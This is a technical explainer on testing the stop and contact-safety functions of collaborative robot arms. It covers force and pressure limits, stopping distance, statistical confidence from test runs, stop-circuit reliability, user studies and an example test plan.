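False alarms cause less delay if the monitor slows the arm before stopping it. For example, it could slow the arm to half speed for a second at 2.25 Nm and stop it at 2.75 Nm. With the error rates in the first table, this would cause 98 needless slowdowns a shift, which add less than a minute in total, and about one needless stop every two shifts. If the contact is real, the slower arm pushes less hard while the monitor collects more data.

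The reduced speed must still be safe for people nearby. The soldering robot slows to 70% of its normal speed, which Kim and colleagues calculate is safe if a robot arm hits someone's hand, arm or chest, but not their face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the robot works below head height. Protecting the face as well would require slowing to about 43%, which would increase the 9% loss of production.

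Quick recovery can justify a more sensitive threshold, even though it doesn't change the error curve. If the cost of a false stop in the earlier example falls from €4 to €0.40, the total for the low threshold drops to €2.00 an hour, below the €2.65 for the medium one. The company can then accept 30 false stops a shift in exchange for missing only a fifth as many contacts. A category 2 stop speeds recovery because it needs no restart.

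When a person has to check the area before the robot restarts, engineers can save time by showing that person which sensor triggered the stop and at what point in the job. Logging these details also helps engineers find the cause. If the arm keeps stopping at the same point while carrying the same part, the payload setting is probably wrong, and correcting it removes the false stops without making the monitor less sensitive.

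## How stop mechanisms are tested

Engineers need more than one test to find out what a change to a threshold or braking routine did, because an arm can detect a touch quickly but brake slowly, and even one that brakes quickly can press too hard. They can get usable force measurements with a gauge within an hour, but a good stop circuit fails too rarely for them to measure its failure rate by waiting for failures.

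### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between first contact and the moment the software registers it, so testers need to record when contact begins. An ordinary force gauge may start recording too late. The gauge Svarny and colleagues used takes a reading every millisecond, but only once the force has reached 20 newtons. With a soft spring of 10 newtons per millimetre and an arm moving at 4 centimetres per second, it would miss the first 50 milliseconds of contact. Testers can capture the start of contact with a strip of foil that closes an electrical circuit when touched, provided one computer logs both the foil's signal and the robot's.

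The robot's own force estimate is a poor substitute for a gauge. In the Munich collision tests described in *IROS 2022 Experiment Description*, an arm that reacts by holding its position hit the imitation calf at 0.25 metres per second. The gauge measured an average peak of 121 newtons, while the robot's estimate peaked at 65 newtons. The estimate probably lags too much to follow such a short peak.

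### Stopping time and distance

Stopping time is measured from the trigger until the last joint stops moving. It is usually longest at top speed, with the heaviest load and the arm outstretched. Manufacturers typically publish figures for one third, two thirds and the full amount of speed, load and extension. Testers should repeat the measurement in the finished cell, because a heavy gripper or a worn brake lengthens the stop. They should use the longest result, because the protective distance depends on it.

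Testers also need to check the limits in a robot's safety settings against the job it will do. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes settings that allow a robot 300 milliseconds and 30 centimetres to stop. That distance may be acceptable when a person is walking up to the arm, but not when their hand is 5 centimetres in front of it.

### Contact force and pressure

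Testers measure how hard a robot hits by letting it run into a gauge about as stiff as a body part. The gauge developed by DGUV's research institute imitates flesh with a plastic pad and a spring. A sensor measures the total force, and a thin film shows how the pressure is distributed. Testers need both measurements because a narrow edge can hurt at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface. For the back of the hand, they use a hard pad and a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre. The Munich researchers imitated the calf with a softer pad and a spring of 60 newtons per millimetre.

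ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) is a test method that treats crushing and impact separately. A gauge bolted to a table behaves like a trapped hand rather than a free one, so for impacts, testers can either let the gauge move or convert the readings from a fixed gauge. The method covers robots for professional use but not consumer or medical robots.

The safety standard allows twice as much force during the first half-second of contact as afterward for every part of the body except the skull and face. For the hand, the limit drops from 280 newtons to 140.

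A contact can be brief even when the hand is trapped, if the robot backs away quickly. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) showed in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification defines "transient" contact partly by how long it lasts and partly by whether the person can recoil. A tester can therefore justify either the transient or the quasi-static limit when a hand is trapped only briefly.

Kirschner and colleagues also checked the two-mass model from the discussion of first impacts, which converts a force limit into a permitted speed. They treated the hand as immovable, calculated a speed for each of four robot arms, and drove each arm into a gauge at two positions. The force exceeded 280 newtons in five of the eight cases. The highest reading was 427 newtons, from an arm that produced only 292 when it struck the gauge 20 centimetres further from its base. A measurement at one position is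 therefore weak evidence about the rest of the workspace.

Individual impacts can exceed a force limit even when their average is below it. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, the average of 60 gauge readings, corrected for the foam, was below the 140-newton limit. But if the readings follow a bell curve, about one impact in three exceeded the limit. Some of the scatter came from hitting the gauge off-centre, so careful alignment would reduce it.

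Kirschner and colleagues took about 50 minutes to find a permissible speed for one contact point, testing six speeds with three repeats at each. Testing three points for two body parts would take more than five hours, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the cell.

### Where the force limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a small metal block against 100 adults at 29 places on the body until they reported pain. The force limits for blunt contact come from a survey of older literature, so Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call them preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

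Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places. For slow pressing, an operator turned a crank and the volunteer released the pressure with a switch once it became slightly painful. For impacts, a pendulum struck the volunteer a little faster each time until they said it hurt. These are some of the limits the researchers propose for blunt contact:

| Place on the body | Slow pressing | Impact |
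|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Shoulder muscle | 100 N | 110 N |
| Lower back | 110 N | 180 N |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

The values for the hand are close to the standard's 140 and 280 newtons. But for the back and shoulders, the standard allows 420 newtons in a brief contact, more than twice the proposed limit for the lower back. People tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in slow pressing, so the standard's factor of two is roughly right overall, though it is far too high for the shoulder muscle.

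Each proposed limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, the same percentile that the standard uses for its pressure limits. Three quarters of people would therefore already feel slight pain at the limit. They are protected from harm because injury takes more force than pain. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which injury took about three times the force that first caused pain.

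Pain thresholds also depend on who is tested and what hits them. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 with a pendulum. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives their 75th-percentile threshold at the shoulder muscle as 272 newtons for a rounded cylinder and 168 for a wedge. Both values are well above the 110 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose. Han and colleagues left the arm free to move, whereas Behrens and colleagues strapped it in place and also tested women, who had lower thresholds in some body regions.

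A larger contact surface does not always hurt less. Lucas and colleagues pressed three metal blocks against the arms and hands of 11 men. On the bone above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the 7-millimetre-wide block, 64 with the 14-millimetre block and 32 with the 24-millimetre block. The 14-millimetre block needed the most force to cause pain at all six places tested. The Mainz researchers used a block of that size, so their results may not carry over to larger or smaller robot parts. The same survey of robot hands found no standard for the pinching and crushing that several robot fingers can cause.

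### The January 2026 review of the limits

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review that Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli published in January 2026, reconstructs how the standard derives speed limits from pain thresholds. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adopted this method unchanged. The review disputes three of the method's assumptions.

The standard sets a lower force limit for trapped body parts, but its formula for the permitted speed still uses the mass of a body part that can recoil. A trapped hand can't recoil, so its flesh absorbs nearly all the energy of the impact. Zanella and colleagues propose treating the mass of a trapped body part as infinite, which would lower the permitted speed, most of all for the neck, arms and hands.

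They also object to the standard's estimate of the robot's mass, which is the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts, whatever its pose. The mass a person feels in a collision depends on the robot's pose and the direction of impact. The standard's estimate is usually too high, which slows the robot needlessly, but in some poses it is too low, so the permitted speed may be unsafe.

Finally, the standard assumes a completely inelastic collision, in which the arm and the body part don't rebound, but in real collisions they do to some extent. Zanella and colleagues derive the same speed limit from the moment when the flesh is most compressed, before any rebound, so dropping the assumption changes the justification for the limit but not its value.

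The other two assumptions greatly affect the calculated speed limit. For a Franka arm that might hit someone's hand, the limit falls from 2.2 metres per second under the least cautious assumptions to about 0.3 under the most cautious. If the arm might hit a trapped face, the limit is 0.1.

The review relies on calculations, and earlier measurements by Kirschner and colleagues suggest that its corrections don't make the formula reliable. They tested the same corrections, an immovable hand and a robot mass that depends on the pose, on a Franka arm, and the force was 24% above the intended value at one position and 48% above it at the other. The review would apply the lower limit for sustained contact, which halves the speed, but an error of that size could still take the force over the limit. The formula can provide a starting speed, but the force at that speed has to be checked with the gauge.

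### The maximum-force test for Class I robots

ISO 10218-1:2025 adds a test to show that a robot belongs in Class I, the lightest class. The tester measures how hard the arm can clamp something downwards and sideways, and neither force may exceed 50 newtons. The arm must meet this limit without a safety function that restricts its force, so it can't push harder even if such a function fails.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that 50 newtons is below the pain limits from Mainz for every part of the body. They found that the final draft gives the smallest contact area as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another. On the smaller area, 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which they also consider below the pain limits.

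Newer experiments leave less margin. Behrens and colleagues propose 40 newtons for the jaw muscle, and a pressure limit below 100 newtons per square centimetre for 19 of the 25 places they list. Their pressure values for slow pressing come from only 11 people, so they are more a reason for further tests than a refutation. The installer of a Class I robot must also assess its tool, since a blade can cut with far less than 50 newtons.

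### Unintended stops per hour and missed stops per contact

Testers count unintended stops by running the robot through its normal job with nobody touching it. The run should include a cold start, every load and the fastest movements. They count missed stops by touching the robot many times in different places and recording each contact that fails to stop it.

A clean record shows less than it seems to. If a robot misses a share p of all contacts, the probability that it detects 300 in a row is:

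(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A robot that misses 1% of stop commands has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a miss. A robot with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass, so after 300 such trials testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n trials without a miss is about 3/n. Similarly, after N hours without a false stop, the upper limit on the false-stop rate is about 3/N per hour.

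| Clean record | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 contacts, none missed | 9.5% missed |
| 300 contacts, none missed | 1% missed |
| 3,000 contacts, none missed | 0.1% missed |
| 40 hours, no false stop | One every 13 hours |
| 300 hours, no false stop | One every 100 hours |

A single miss in 300 contacts raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent. If a machine taps the same spot on a robot's arm 300 times, the result is strong evidence about that spot but tells testers almost nothing about the elbow. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing with delays, blocked views and conditions the software was not trained on. It adds that a single unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials, so testers should report the worst event as well as the failure rate.

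### Recovery

A recovery succeeds if the person is free, the robot doesn't hit anyone again, and the robot can finish its job. The Munich researchers therefore also measured how far the arm moved from the point of contact, since a long retreat makes a second collision more likely and the job harder to resume. Testers should also check that the robot stays still until someone restarts it, and that it hasn't dropped or shifted what it was carrying.

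### Reliability of the stop circuit

Performance level d (PL d) requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by testing alone, one robot would have to run for about 342 years without a dangerous failure. A test of 300 contacts without a miss shows, with the same confidence, only that the robot misses less than about 1% of contacts. If people touch the robot once every 800 hours, a 1% miss rate means one miss every 80,000 hours, which is more than 12 times the PL d limit.

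Engineers therefore calculate the failure rate from manufacturers' failure data for the switches, relays and controllers, the circuit's structure, and the share of faults the circuit can detect. Ferraro and colleagues note that an unmonitored single channel can reach PL b. The 2025 standard also accepts PL d from a single channel with regular self-tests, if the calculated rate is below 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours.

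Adding a second channel greatly reduces the risk if the two fail independently. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a daily check finds any fault. Both would then fail on the same day about once in 40 billion hours. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for instance when water gets into a shared connector, a double failure happens about once in 50 million hours. Shared causes then account for nearly all the remaining risk, so engineers use different components or separate cable routes.

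These calculations assume that the circuit detects its own faults. Engineers check this by causing faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. They cut one of two wires, connect the wires to each other, freeze a sensor's reading or delay a message. After each fault, the circuit has to stop the robot or prevent it from starting.

If one relay's contacts stick together, the second relay still stops the arm when somebody presses the button, so the fault goes unnoticed. Unless the circuit detects the fault and blocks the restart, one more fault will disable the button.

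Fault injection tests only the faults that engineers have listed, and suppliers can't quote a failure rate for software errors. For software, engineers rely on a strict development process and keep the safety program short enough to check thoroughly. This is difficult with a learned program, which is another reason to keep it out of the stop circuit.

### Whether people can find and use the stop

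Even a reliable stop button is of little use to a visitor who doesn't know where it is. A user study can test separately whether people find the control, understand what it does, and use it in time. Asking participants to point to the control tests only whether they can find it. To test understanding, researchers can ask what will happen to the robot's arm and its load after a press. Testing whether people use the control in time requires a situation in which they want the robot to stop.

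Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing with the people who will work near the robot, including those with little experience of it. Engineers from the same laboratory are convenient volunteers, but they already know what a red button on a yellow background means and are used to pressing it.

Volunteers who expect a hazard, as in the old stop-button experiments and the CALM study, react faster than people absorbed in their work. Expectation also affects pain studies, because people tense their muscles before a blow. Behrens and colleagues prevented this by giving volunteers sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, but that method can't be used to study whether people notice danger.

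In a better design, people do an ordinary job beside the robot and aren't told that a fault is coming. Later, the arm makes a clearly wrong but harmless movement, perhaps behind a transparent screen. The researchers record when each person looks up, reaches for the stop and presses it, and explain the deception afterwards. Volunteers still know they are in a study and that nobody is likely to let them get hurt, so they may wait longer than they would at work.

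Each person can be properly surprised only once. Even if all 20 people in a study stop the robot, up to 14% of similar users might fail to stop it. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would require a study of 300 people, all of whom stopped the robot, so a company can't treat a small user study as proof that workers will protect themselves.

### A test plan for an arm that pauses on touch

Consider a lightweight arm that carries parts of up to 1 kilogram across a table at no more than a quarter of a metre per second. A worker's hand may be lying on the table. If anyone touches the arm, it brakes and waits until the worker presses "continue". The numbers of trials and several of the pass criteria below are choices that a company would have to justify in its risk assessment:

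| Measure | Trials | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 120 contacts at six points on the arm and two speeds | Every delay at most 50 ms |
| Stopping time and distance | 60 stops at three speeds, with and without the load, arm outstretched | Longest stop at most 300 ms and 5 cm |
| Force and pressure on a trapped hand | 60 contacts at six positions above the table | Every peak below 250 N, below 125 N after half a second and below 30 N after one second; pressure within the limits |
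| Missed stops | 300 touches by 30 people in varied places and directions | None missed |
| Unintended stops | 300 hours of normal work without contact | At most three |
| Recovery | After each of the 300 touches | No movement before "continue", no second contact, no dropped part |
| Stop circuit | Calculation for PL d, then every fault on the list three times | Calculated rate within the limit; the arm stops or refuses to start every time |
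| Use of the emergency stop | 60 first-time users, one unannounced fault each | At least 57 stop the arm |

The force tests come before anyone touches the arm. Their first two limits are about 10% below the standard's, to allow for gauge errors and differences between arms. A company that accepts the review's argument about trapped hands would also limit the peak force to 140 newtons. That limit could decide whether an arm passes. The Franka arm that Kirschner and colleagues tested reached 289 newtons at 0.4 metres per second, which scales down to roughly 180 newtons at 0.25 metres per second.

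The 30-newton criterion addresses clamping. Based on the Munich results, an arm that only freezes would probably fail it, but one that floats after a short pause could pass.

Three unintended stops in 300 hours would mean the true rate is probably below one in 39 hours, or about one every five shifts. The 300 touches support a miss rate of at most 1% only if they are independent, but ten touches by the same person are likely to be similar. Testers should therefore assign the place, direction and moment of each touch at random instead of letting people choose.

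If the arm misses a touch, the engineers have to find the cause, correct it and start the count again. Repeating the test until the arm passes would prove little. An arm that misses 1% of touches has only a 5% chance of passing any one attempt, but it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.
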